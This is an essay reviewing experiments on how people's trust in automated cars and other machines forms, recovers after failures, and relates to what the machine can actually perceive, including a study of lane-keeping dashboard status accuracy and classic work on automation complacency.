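Psychologists in Germany tracked people's trust during their first drive in a simulated Level 3 car. The 31 participants, mostly students, played Tetris for a prize while the car drove along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale before trying the car, after a practice session, and after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres.

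Everyone experienced one minor malfunction during the practice session. Among those whose car had no further malfunction, average trust was 4.6 before the practice, 4.9 after it, and 5.7 after the last overtake. Trust rose within a single session, but it was already above the middle of the scale before anyone had seen the car do anything. So some of the trust that seems to form within minutes is trust that people bring with them, perhaps from advertising, other cars, or a general belief that machines make few mistakes.

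A takeover request early in the drive lowered trust from 5.5 to 5.3, but trust was back at 5.5 after the next overtake. About half the participants then experienced a second malfunction. As in the practice session, the car signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the roadside by itself. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 and was back at 5.7 one overtake later. By the seventh overtake, they trusted the car about as much as those who had seen only the practice malfunction. A second takeover request at the end lowered trust in both groups, and trust had not recovered when the session finished.

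In a follow-up with 47 people, the psychologists told some participants in advance what could confuse the car's sensors and let them practise with the emergency stop. When the malfunction came, these participants' trust hardly changed, from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among those who had received no explanation fell from 5.60 to 5.13. Supporters of the calibration view would expect this, since people learn nothing new from a failure they already knew could happen. But if the participants had taken the explanation into account, they should have trusted the car less from the start, and their starting trust was not significantly lower. The explanation may only have given them an excuse for the fault when it happened.

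*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) reports an experiment in which 26 students in South Korea practised for five minutes in a Level 3 simulator and then received four takeover requests. Trust rose and then levelled off. The half who started with less trust gained about 1.4 points out of 7 over the first three requests. The other half gained 0.7, and their rise was statistically significant only after the first request. Some of this difference may be an artefact of dividing the students by their first rating, because people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one next time, whatever happens in between.

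Takeover requests lowered trust in Germany and accompanied a rise in trust in South Korea. Either response makes sense, because a request shows both that the car has reached a limit and that it can detect the limit and warn the driver. The South Korean students had already experienced one request in practice and always received a warning, so by the end they had good evidence that the alarm worked but none about failures that come without a warning.

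It is also unclear what people count as one experience. In one of Proctor's trials at Jaguar Land Rover, 40 people each spent a total of 32 minutes in a small driverless pod that travelled at about 6 mph. Half took eight four-minute trips, and half took four eight-minute trips. The people who took more trips reported higher trust.

If this result holds, trust depends on how many times people use a system rather than on how long or how far they travel with it. A driver who switches on her lane-steering for ten short trips would then trust it more than one who covers the same distance in one go. But the result is shaky. Trust was higher in the short-trip group throughout and rose about equally in both groups, so they may have differed from the start, and Proctor reports no significance tests. He also gave six people 24 short trips over three days. Their trust rose fastest in the first few trips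 but was still rising on the third day, which suggests that trust begins to form within minutes but takes longer to settle.

### Losing trust and getting it back

In another of Proctor's trials, 25 people took nine trips in the pod. On the fifth, it drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 centimetres away, and lost power. Another 25 people experienced the same incident on their first trip. Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. The people who had already taken four good trips regained their trust immediately, and by the seventh trip they trusted the pod more than they had before the incident. The others took about seven trips to return to their initial level of trust. After nine trips, the two groups gave identical ratings.

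The running tally reproduces some of this. With the weights used above, a failure on the first trip lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.29, and one on the fifth trip lowers it from 0.75 to 0.55, which is nearly the same drop. Both groups have eight successes and one failure in total, so both finish at 0.67. But trust recovers too slowly in the tally. After the later failure, it would take nine good trips to return to 0.75, whereas the real passengers needed only one or two.

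Proctor suggests that people who already knew what the pod could do may have seen the failure as a momentary glitch. If so, they had used their first trips to decide what sort of machine it was and then explained the failure to fit, rather than only counting successes and failures. Our driver, after forty minutes of faultless steering, is like the passengers whose trust recovered at once. She might also treat a first odd lurch as a glitch, and she could be wrong.

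Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, found people less forgiving. He had 122 students take seven drives in a simulator, and their trust rose over the first three. On the fourth drive the car met a hazard, and depending on the group it avoided the hazard, asked the driver to take over, or failed to respond. Trust fell after both the request and the failure, and only partly recovered over the last three drives.

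The German participants' trust recovered within one overtake, perhaps because their car handled its own malfunction by stopping safely, whereas in Mishler's experiment the driver had to deal with the hazard. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a simple takeover request early in the German drive caused only a brief dip in trust.

Trust can fall as quickly as it forms when failures are repeated. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), participants took four simulated drives of about five minutes each, and in every one the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the drives to 28% afterwards. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.7 after drives in which the car warned them about the problem and 3.9 after drives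 without a warning. The researchers discarded data from 22 of the 72 volunteers because of invalid runs. Because every drive included a failure, the remaining 50 had little chance to regain trust in the car.

All these results concern what people say. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) also asked people what they would do. They showed 42 students video clips, averaging 26 seconds, of an automated car approaching a hazard. Half the students began with ten clips in which the car handled the hazard every time, and the other half with ten in which it failed every time. Each student then watched 20 more clips, in which the car failed once, four times or six times. They did this in three sessions, one for each failure rate.

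Students who had seen only successes readjusted their stated trust within about two clips, and those who had seen only failures did so within about four, which is less than two minutes of viewing. After that, average trust ratings were higher for more reliable cars.

Two clips are too few for people to work out a car's reliability. If a car fails in 6 clips out of 20, a viewer has nearly an even chance of seeing no failure in the first two. The students were rating the situation they had just watched. Their ratings fell after a failure and rose again after the next success. If every viewer gave a 6 after a success and a 2 after a failure, the group would average 5.8 for a car that failed in 5% of clips and 4.8 for one that failed in 30%. The group would look well calibrated even though no individual had learned the failure rate.

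Their choices followed a different pattern. Ayoub and colleagues paused each clip before the outcome and asked whether the viewer would take over. The answers hardly varied with the car's reliability, but they still depended on the first ten clips. Students who had begun with successes gave answers that matched the car's performance more often, which the researchers read as greater reliance on it. Since the car handled the situation in most clips, someone who never chose to take over would have matched its performance most of the time. The failures also happened only in bad weather, which may have served as a hint, and deciding about a video is very different from driving. Still, people may revise what they say about a machine and go on relying on it as before.

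The best-known example of this gap is an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, the researchers set off a smoke alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The robot then pointed participants towards an unfamiliar exit, away from the door they had come in through. All 26 followed it, including those it had guided badly.

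In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Some participants may have doubted that the fire was real, or assumed that a robot in an official building knew something they didn't. They may also have thought that finding a meeting room and leading an evacuation were separate skills. Even so, the robot's recent failure did not stop anyone in the main experiment from relying on it under time pressure.

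### What a flawless record proves

If a machine completes *n* trials without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The rule comes from asking how often a machine could fail and still produce a clean record by luck. If it fails with probability *p* on each mile, and the miles are independent, the chance of *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, or when *p* is about 3/*n*. A machine with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once. A machine with a lower rate could easily have had no failures, so we cannot tell from a clean record how far below 3/*n* the rate is.

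Lee and Moray's operators had seen 25 good runs before the first pump fault. By the rule of three, this excluded only fault rates above about 12%. The actual rate was 2 faults in 60 runs, or about 3%, so the operators could not have told from the first 25 runs whether to expect faults at this rate or none at all.

Urmson has used the example of 1,800 miles without a failure, which rules out only failure rates above 3/1,800, or one per 600 miles. Many drivers would still find that record convincing, since it amounts to a couple of months of ordinary driving. Our driver's forty minutes at 110 km/h, or about 45 miles, rule out only rates above one failure per 15 miles. Five minutes at 65 mph rules out only rates above about one failure per two miles, and hardly anyone would consider buying a car that unreliable.

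In the United States, people drive roughly 85 million miles for every road death. To show that a car is no worse than this, someone would have to watch it drive about 255 million miles without a death. At 12,000 miles a year, that would take one driver about 21,000 years.

This comparison is a little unfair to the car, because most missed obstacles would end in a fright or a dented bumper, even if nobody intervened. If one failure in a thousand would kill somebody, the car could match the human figure while failing as often as once in 85,000 miles. A driver would need 255,000 miles without a failure to establish that the car was at least that reliable. That would still take her 21 years, and 1,800 miles would provide less than 1% of the evidence she needs.

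A manufacturer can gather evidence much faster. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, would cover 255 million miles in under three months. But if people are supervising those cars, the record reflects the car and driver together. A long stretch without deaths is weak evidence that drivers could safely stop watching, because it might mean that the software rarely fails or that drivers usually catch it when it does. The record also reflects the software running at the time, and an update may make the car better or worse.

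The rule of three also assumes that the miles ahead will resemble the miles already driven. A driver who has commuted 1,800 miles along one motorway in dry weather has observed the system only in those conditions, and she may never have come across a stopped vehicle in her lane.

### Is fast trust a mistake?

Someone who trusts a machine more after ten successes than after none is reasoning correctly. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a standard for how much more. A person who starts with no idea of the success rate and then sees *n* successes in a row should expect the next one with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 0.92 after ten successes. The newcomer in our table had reached only 0.86, so she was slightly too cautious by this standard.

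After 1,800 flawless miles, Laplace's formula puts the chance that the next mile will also go well at about 99.94%. A driver is right to feel sure of the next mile, but she should not be as sure of all the miles to come. Her record is still consistent with a failure every 600 miles, or about 20 in a year of driving 12,000 miles. Each time she looks at her phone, she is probably right that nothing will happen in the next few seconds, but she may look thousands of times.

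Fast trust seems to me mostly a fair reading of the evidence people have, but the sample is far too small for what they then do with it. An ideal reasoner in our driver's seat would also have grown more confident over those forty minutes, but still couldn't have told from them whether the car fails once in a hundred miles or once in a million. Participants who forgave the algorithm's mistakes because they had caught them did misread the evidence, though, and so, probably, did the people who followed a robot that had just led them the wrong way. If passengers really do count trips rather than time, that is an error too.

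This makes it less likely that experience alone will make trust match the machine's reliability, as proponents of the calibration view hope. It also means that the speed at which trust forms matters less than the erosion view suggests. If trust took six months to form instead of five minutes, it would rest on about 6,000 miles of driving, which is only enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 2,000 miles.

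Observing the right events could help. The car in the first section's invented table detected 60% of stopped vehicles. Its chance of detecting six in a row is less than 5%, so a driver who watched it approach six stopped vehicles would probably have seen it miss at least one. But with only 10 stopped vehicles in every 1,000, she would have to meet about 600 vehicles to see six stopped ones. She would also have to remember those six separately from the other 594.

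## Whether people learn what a machine can and cannot perceive

A driver can know how often her car fails without knowing where it fails. She would need to know where to realize that she should brake for the van, and to learn that she has to sort the car's failures by scene.

A driver supervising an automated car will find it hard to tell what the software has detected, because she sees only the road and the car's movements. If the car slows smoothly as it approaches a queue, she can't tell whether the software detected the stationary cars at the back of the queue or only the moving car in front, whose driver braked for the queue.

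Smooth approaches would teach her only slowly whether her car detects stopped vehicles. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that it always does and that it never does. If it always does, every approach to one goes smoothly. If it never does, perhaps 95% still go smoothly, because there is usually another car to follow or the stopped vehicle is out of her lane. A car that never detects them has about a 60% chance of ten smooth approaches in a row (0.95^10), so after ten, her confidence that her car detects them should have risen only from 50% to about 63%. If she could see whether the car had detected the stopped vehicle, she would know after one approach.

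Without them, she will probably rely on her own eyesight and assume that the car detects whatever she can see clearly. How well this works depends on how closely the car's perception matches hers.

### Guessing what a classifier will do

There is some evidence that people and image classifiers agree more than engineers once thought about what a picture looks like. An image classifier is software that assigns a picture to a category, and researchers can construct pictures that fool it, such as a pattern of coloured blobs that it labels "bagel". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether ordinary people could work out which label a classifier had given such pictures.

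In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such pictures and chose between the classifier's label for each one and a label taken at random from another picture. They picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When the alternative was the classifier's second choice (for example, "pretzel" instead of "bagel"), 91% of people still picked its first choice more often. People also did better than chance with coloured static that earlier researchers had called unrecognisable to humans, and with handwritten digits altered so that the software misread them.

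Guessing would give 50%, so someone who knew the answer for about half the pictures and guessed the rest would do about as well as the 74% reported. People also may not have been predicting the machine at all, but just saying what the blobs looked like to them. In one version, the researchers asked what each picture showed without mentioning a machine, and the answers matched the classifier's labels about as well as before.

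The task was also easier than the driver's. Participants knew that the software had labelled every picture and only had to pick its label from two options. Our driver is given no options and needs to know whether the software will register the van at all.

Other evidence suggests that a supervisor's own eyesight is a poor guide to what a machine will get wrong. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared three sets of human labels with thirteen classifiers on 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. The classifiers were more accurate overall, at 84.5% to 90%, compared with about 82% for people. The classifiers also tended to share the same mistakes, even when the researchers trained them on different people's labels, while people made different ones.

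The researchers then sorted the pictures by difficulty. When the classifiers' confidence rose by ten points, their accuracy rose by about ten points, but human accuracy rose by only about one. So the pictures that were hard for the classifiers were mostly not the ones that were hard for people. But the classifiers did do worse on pictures where people took longer or disagreed with each other.

If this carries over to roads, a driver who finds a scene hard to make out has good reason to doubt the car too, but a scene she finds easy is a much weaker reason to trust it. Fog fits this pattern. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested five object detectors on scenes containing a stop sign, mostly in simulation. Fog and a low sun hurt detection most, and partly hidden signs and greater distances also hurt it. A driver can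 notice all of these through the windscreen. The detectors were general-purpose research models, not the software in any production car, and production cars may also use radar or other sensors.

The van is the opposite case, since it is standing in clear view and gives her eyes no trouble at all.

### Fifty examples, with the answers

People can learn a machine's odd weaknesses if someone shows them its mistakes. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, used a model that answered questions about photographs, such as "How many people are there?" It had some consistent quirks, such as sometimes naming the main colour of the whole picture when asked the colour of a small object, and often answering "2" when asked to count.

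The researchers first asked 88 people, none of whom had used the model, to predict whether it would answer correctly. The participants expected a correct answer 75% of the time, but the model was right only about 62% of the time. They were particularly optimistic about counting, which models of this kind did badly. Counting a few people in a photograph is easy for us, and expecting it to be easy for the model is the same mistake as trusting the car with the van.

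In the main experiment, each participant saw one question paired with 100 photographs and predicted whether the model would answer correctly for each. For the first 50, some participants learned after each prediction whether the model had been right. Nobody received feedback on the last 50. Those who had received it earlier predicted correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for those who hadn't. In a harder version, participants had to predict the model's exact answer out of a thousand possible ones, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%.

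This is the best evidence so far for the calibration view, but the experiment split 28 people across two tasks, with and without feedback, so each condition had only about seven. Repeating one question also made the model's habits easier to spot than they would be in ordinary use.

Our driver is unlikely to get training like this, because she seldom meets a stopped vehicle and nobody tells her afterwards whether the car had detected it. Even a summary meant to help can mislead. When the researchers grouped photographs that had produced the same answer, learners found the training easier but then did worse on single photographs (42% against 51%).

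These experiments tested the vision systems of their day on still images, and newer systems may fail in ways that are easier or harder to predict. A driver also has to predict failures at speed, and may have to relearn them after a software update.

### Drivers compared with engineers

Studies of drivers are less encouraging, though their results are mixed. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, asked three engineers to rate how reliably their automated car would handle nine urban situations. The car was a converted Renault Twizy that a Dutch research programme was developing for a university campus. Then 62 people with no experience of automated vehicles approached the same situations in a simulator. The simulator paused before the car had dealt with each situation, and participants rated how sure they were that it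 would cope.

| Situation | Participants' median (out of 5) | Engineers' median (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 3 | 4 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 4 |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 |
| Junction | 4 | 3 |
| Uphill | 5 | 4 |

The ratings differed significantly in these five situations. They didn't in the other four, although that is only weak evidence of agreement. For the roundabout, the engineers disagreed so much among themselves that there was hardly a shared expert view to match.

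People's explanations are more useful than their scores. They were uneasy where they could not see obstacles or oncoming traffic clearly, as with the bus. At the junction, where a truck was crossing, most thought the car would be fine, often because they expected its sensors to detect the truck. The engineers were worried about whether the sensors would detect it. We would expect this pattern if people judged what the car could see by what they could see themselves.

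I would not conclude much more from the study. The engineers' ratings were opinions about a car that was not yet ready for the road, so nobody knows whose ratings were more accurate. Participants received no feedback, so the study measured newcomers' expectations rather than what drivers learn. Their general trust in automated vehicles rose slightly, from 4.13 to 4.36 out of 7, even though the simulator had never shown them the car handling any of the nine situations.

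*Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018), a study on real roads, found that people did learn something. In it, 106 employees of the Dutch road authority rated how far they trusted Level 2 cars in twelve motorway situations. They did this before driving Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo cars for about 20 minutes, straight afterwards, and two weeks later. Each person drove or rode in two of the cars.

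Trust rose for keeping lane and distance in normal traffic (from 4.21 to 4.62 out of 5) and for a vehicle ahead braking hard (from 3.49 to 4.04). It fell for heavy rain, night driving, a lane that ends, a deer crossing the road, and curves. A general rise or fall in enthusiasm could not explain changes in both directions. The researchers count these seven changes as better calibration, and most of them lasted two weeks.

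Trust fell most for curves, from 3.63 to 2.81, where most of the drivers had felt the car stray out of its lane. They could notice that without knowing what the car had detected. Trust in the car's ability to brake for a deer also fell, from 2.69 to 2.20, although nobody met one. The researchers suggest that people may have reasoned from what they had seen to what they hadn't. People may also have been told about the car's limits, since the event began with a presentation on partial automation and an expert sat beside the driver on every trip, explaining the car's functions. The study can't separate these two explanations, so it doesn't show that experience alone calibrates trust.

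It also shows that people can miss some of a system's limits. None of the cars could detect animals, yet the average trust rating for the deer was still above 2 afterwards. Trust in following a motorcycle instead of a car barely changed on the day, from 3.50 to 3.43, and fell to 3.15 only two weeks later. Walker and colleagues cite a test in which warning systems failed to detect motorcycles adequately in more than 40% of cases, compared with about 4% for cars. Drivers can easily see a motorcycle themselves, so neither their eyesight nor twenty uneventful minutes would lead them to expect such a large difference.

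### What changes when someone states the limits

Watching an automated car teaches people little about whether it can detect deer and motorcycles, so the obvious remedy is to tell them. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, recruited 56 people for a simulator experiment, of whom 48 finished. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a fully automated car with an emergency stop button and met five hazards on each drive, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction. One version of the car could handle four of the hazards and the other only one. Participants earned points for time spent in automated mode and for stopping the car when necessary. They lost points for unnecessary stops and lost the most for crashing.

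On the first drive, participants did not know what the car could do. Before the second, a researcher read out a description of the car's limits and the reasons for them. One reason was that the supplier had fitted a cheap camera, and such cameras can struggle in fog, rain, snow or bright light. The reasons were meant to help people think of other situations in which the car might fail.

| Car | Trust before explanation (%) | Trust after explanation (%) |
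|---|---|---|
| Handles 1 hazard in 5 | 32.4 | 65.4 |
| Handles 4 hazards in 5 | 54.2 | 70.5 |

Hearing about the cars' limits made people trust both cars more, especially the weaker one. The gap in average trust shrank from about 22 points to 5, although the stronger car could still handle four times as many of the hazards as the weaker one. Trust therefore reflected capability less well after the explanation than before.

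The participants may not have been confused. The researchers told them that trusting the system meant trusting that it "does what it says on the box", so someone who had heard that the car couldn't cope with fog could be quite sure that it would do badly there, as described. On this reading, the 65% measures how predictable participants thought the car was.

Their behaviour gives this some support. Excluding extreme values, average unnecessary stops rose from 0.47 to 2.67 in the weak car and fell slightly in the strong car, from 1.73 to 1.36. People in the weak car reported twice as much trust but also stopped it more often when it would have managed without them. They had become more cautious, but not much better at judging when to stop it.

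A weakness of the experiment is that the explanation always came before the second drive. A control group of 15 who heard no explanation showed no significant change between drives, which partly addresses this, but they drove a different car the second time. Still, the result fits the German simulator experiment described earlier, in which people who had heard what could confuse the car's sensors did not start out trusting it significantly less. Telling people the limits seems to change what they expect and how they interpret a failure more than it lowers their trust, though this does not mean they will brake in time.

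### Showing what the car detects

A description given in advance also can't tell the driver whether the vehicle has detected a particular van. A display could in principle, and people want one. When Walker and colleagues asked the participants in their comparison with engineers what information had been missing, 35% of the answers mentioned a picture of what the vehicle "sees", and another 24% mentioned an indication of how confident it was.

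A detection display draws the objects that the software has found, so a driver can notice a missed van only by comparing the screen with the road. If she looks only at the screen, the display will reassure her even though the software has missed the van. Walker and colleagues mention a study in which showing people the objects in the car's path raised their trust. That is an improvement if their trust was too low, but the increase alone isn't evidence of calibration.

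An uncertainty display shows how well the system is coping overall. The same paper describes two simulator experiments with such displays, both in poor visibility. In Helldin and colleagues' experiment, seven bars showed how able the car was to keep driving itself. People who had the bars trusted the car less and spent less time looking at the road, but took over faster when they had to. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, people with continuous feedback also trusted the car less in poor visibility, but they watched the road more and did fewer other tasks.

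The two experiments found opposite effects of an uncertainty display on how much people look at the road. Perhaps Helldin's participants relied on the bars instead of watching for themselves. That would be reasonable if the bars were accurate, and in both experiments the researchers could make the display accurate because they knew how reliable the simulated car was. A real car has to estimate its own reliability, and that estimate may also be wrong.

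Even an accurate signal may not help if people can't interpret it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed some participants how confident their model was in its top five answers, and showed others which parts of the photograph had most influenced its answer. None of these aids significantly improved people's predictions beyond what feedback alone had done. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns that weren't there. Yet the model's full output did contain useful information, because a small neural network trained on it predicted the model's failures 81% of the time. This suggests designers should turn the internal signals into a plain warning instead of leaving the driver to interpret them.

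### A lane display checked against a second camera

Many cars already have a simple display of this kind. A lane keeping system steers to keep the car between the lane markings, and a dashboard symbol shows whether the system detects them. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined whether drivers can rely on that symbol.

The researchers used about 11 hours (39,800 seconds) of real driving in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. The recordings came from a collection of drives in which lane keeping was difficult. Each car carried an extra windscreen camera running openpilot, an independent driver-assistance program that outputs its own confidence level for the lane lines. The researchers also decoded the car's internal messages, which contained the lane status and the driver's steering force.

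The researchers first checked whether the status changed when the markings became harder to see, and found that it did so only erratically. The cars showed "not detected" in about 20% of seconds on clear markings and about 30% where something hid the markings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Toyotas showed "not detected" less often on faded markings (21% of seconds) than on clear ones (31%). A car's model predicted its status better than the road conditions did.

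These shares depend on both how often the status drops out and how long it stays out. A display that drops out for two seconds in every ten and one that drops out for a minute in every five both show "not detected" 20% of the time, but a driver would experience them very differently. The Toyotas' status dropped out about as often on faded markings as on clear ones, and seems to have come back sooner on the faded ones.

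#### Estimating a truth that nobody recorded

Checking whether the status was right at a given moment was harder, because nobody had recorded, second by second, whether the markings were good enough to detect, and the manufacturers keep their perception data secret. The researchers therefore used a method from medicine, developed for diseases that have several imperfect tests but no perfect one.

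They assumed that each second was either "degraded" (markings hard to perceive) or not, and treated three signals as imperfect tests for it:

- the dashboard status showed "not detected"
- the extra camera's confidence was below 0.5
- the driver steered unusually hard within the next three seconds

Each test has a sensitivity, which is the share of degraded seconds it detects, and a specificity, which is the share of good seconds it correctly passes. The three tests therefore have six unknown numbers, and the overall share of degraded seconds is a seventh. Three yes-or-no signals can combine in eight patterns, and because the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, only seven of them are independent. Seven frequencies are just enough to determine the seven unknowns, provided that the tests make their mistakes independently of one another. A computer starts with random guesses for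 the unknowns, calculates how likely each second is to have been degraded, updates the guesses, and repeats until they settle.

The estimate was that 13% of seconds were degraded and that the status caught 47% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 62%. The extra camera caught 80%. (This part of the analysis used 37,353 of the seconds.) For 10,000 seconds of such driving, the rounded estimates give this picture:

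| | Status "not detected" | Status "detected" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 611 | 689 | 1,300 |
| Not degraded | 1,392 | 7,308 | 8,700 |
| All | 2,003 | 7,997 | 10,000 |

When the dashboard symbol shows "not detected", it is a false alarm about 70% of the time. When it shows "detected", the driver can be about 91% sure that the markings are good, which is only slightly more than the 87% she could have assumed without looking.

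In half of the periods in which the extra camera's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the dashboard never showed "not detected". In the rest, it typically did so at once. The dashboard showed "not detected" during 46% of degraded seconds in the Toyotas, 44% in the Hyundais and 79% in the Honda. These figures can't be used to rank the makes, because there was only one Honda model, the cars drove on different roads, and each make encodes its status differently.

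#### How much weight it can bear

The model's estimate of the true state depends mostly on the extra camera, and nearly always matches the camera's reading when the camera and dashboard disagree. Under the published estimates, about 85% of seconds were degraded when the dashboard showed "detected", the camera had low confidence and the driver did not steer hard. The figure falls to about 6% when the dashboard showed "not detected" and the camera was confident.

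It does so partly because hard steering was linked much more strongly to low camera confidence than to the dashboard status. But the drivers were mostly steering round sharp turns, and once the researchers allowed for the shape of the road, the link between steering and either signal was no longer significant. The turns may therefore have made the camera and the steering agree for reasons that have little to do with the markings. The researchers tested what happens if the status and the camera make errors together, and got estimates between 39% and 45%, but they don't report the same test for the camera and the steering.

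A simpler figure, which requires no statistical model, avoids the problem. The dashboard showed "not detected" in 1,818 (45%) of the 4,054 seconds in which the camera's confidence was low. But this figure compares one vision system with another, and the car's own camera may have detected the lane in some of the remaining seconds. Finding out would require labeling the scenes by hand, which Yang and colleagues propose as the next step.

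There is some evidence that these silent seconds matter. In 78% of them the driver was already steering, usually round a slow, sharp turn. In the other 22%, about 48 seconds in every hour, the car was apparently steering itself. Over the next three seconds, its position in the lane varied about 60% more than in comparable seconds when both systems detected the lane, after allowing for speed, road shape and model. It moved sideways by more than half a metre in 46% of these cases, compared with 6% when both systems detected the lane.

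The position readings come from the same extra camera, at moments when its confidence was low, so some of the movement may be measurement error. The researchers point out that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight. This is only slight evidence against measurement error, because the camera had low confidence in those seconds too.

I think 47% is too precise, but the conclusion behind it probably holds for these cars on difficult roads. A dashboard reading of "detected" is not good evidence that the lane is easy to perceive. I would not apply the figure to ordinary motorway driving, where degraded seconds are rarer, or to obstacles, which the study did not examine.

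Accuracy also matters for learning. Chandrasekaran's participants improved because the feedback they received was true. If a driver uses a display like this one to learn where her car struggles, it will miss about half the failures, and most of the failures it does report will be false alarms.

### What she can find out for herself

A driver can learn the limits that show in how the car moves. If the car drifts wide in bends, she will feel it, and a few bends may be enough for her to learn this. She can also sensibly trust the car less when she has trouble seeing. These useful lessons count against the strongest version of the erosion view, which holds that people learn almost nothing about a machine's limits from using it.

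A driver can't learn from the driver's seat that the software confuses or ignores a kind of object she sees clearly, unless it fails in front of her. Only the machine has a record of what it has detected at any moment, so it must display that record for her to see that a van is missing from it.

The maker can learn such limits far more easily than our driver can. It can drive at a parked van on a test track a hundred times, which would measure a 60% detection rate to within about ten percentage points. Even if she met a hundred stopped vehicles, she wouldn't know which of them the car had detected. The maker also knows which objects it never designed the system to handle, what the last update changed, and what controls the dashboard symbol. An owner's manual usually lists some of this as warnings, without rates, so a driver can't tell a limit she will meet every week from one she may never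 meet.

Even if she knew the exact figure for stopped vehicles, she would still have to be looking at the road when one appeared.

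## Whether a supervisor watches less as the machine gets better

Bainbridge argued that nobody can keep watching closely when a machine hardly ever needs help. Psychologists at the Catholic University of America in Washington tested a version of this idea in the early 1990s. Participants missed a lot of failures, but they missed about as many with fairly good automation as with poor automation. People often cite this work as proof that good automation makes supervisors stop watching, which is a broader claim than the result supports.

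### Four gauges and two other jobs

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people in total used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

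Participants had three tasks at once, each in its own window on a 14-inch monitor. In one window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre. In another, they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The last window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, which the computer monitored for them.

Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved off centre. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the fault cleared by itself after ten seconds unless the participant pressed the right key first. Missing one of these silent failures had no visible consequences.

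| Automation | Malfunctions it caught | Left for the person in each 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable | Alternating between the two every 10 minutes | 2 or 7 |

Participants completed four half-hour sessions. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the final session, so participants had to catch every malfunction themselves.

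The groups started out much alike, but from the second ten-minute block onwards, people whose automation varied caught significantly more of its failures. After the fourth block they caught more than 80%, while people with constant automation stayed at a low level. For a rough comparison, even the better group in the same researchers' study with the complacency scale caught only about half the failures. When the automation stopped altogether, the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others.

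Among people with constant automation, its level of reliability made no significant difference, which somewhat surprised Parasuraman and colleagues. Each level probably had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The number of failures can't explain why the variable group did better. Over the 100 minutes before the shutdown, variable automation left each person 45 malfunctions to catch, between the 20 and 70 left by the two kinds of constant automation.

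The researchers had predicted the advantage of variable automation from what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first use it, and each similar encounter reinforces that view. Someone whose machine behaves the same way in every ten-minute period has no reason to reconsider. Proctor's pod passengers may have dismissed a sudden stop as a glitch for the same reason.

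The experiment is weaker evidence of complacency than it looks. The researchers told participants to catch whatever the automation missed, but also to focus on the tracking and the fuel because the gauges were automated. Anyone who neglected the gauges was therefore partly following instructions. The results also cover the failures people caught and how fast they responded, so they don't show how often anyone looked at the gauges.

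Looking away from an automated task can also be useful. In a companion study, also with 24 people, the computer took over one of the three jobs for ten minutes at a time. People tracked the circle more accurately when the computer was handling one of the other jobs, although the benefits of automation generally shrank with practice. The researchers also asked people what irregularities they had noticed in the automated job. People reported 50% of them for tracking, 40% for the gauges and 25% for the fuel, the most complicated job. They may have noticed others but forgotten them, since the researchers deliberately did not ask after every block.

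### When watching is the only job

In the other 1993 experiment, people had nothing to do but watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and varying the automation's reliability made no difference. So the original effect depended on having other work to do.

This seems to contradict Bainbridge's claim that attention fails after half an hour, but these simulations were busier than a long, quiet watch, with a pointer moving off centre about every 38 seconds. For our driver, the result suggests that a phone is a bigger threat than boredom, at least for the first half hour. Unlike the participants, she doesn't have to do a second job.

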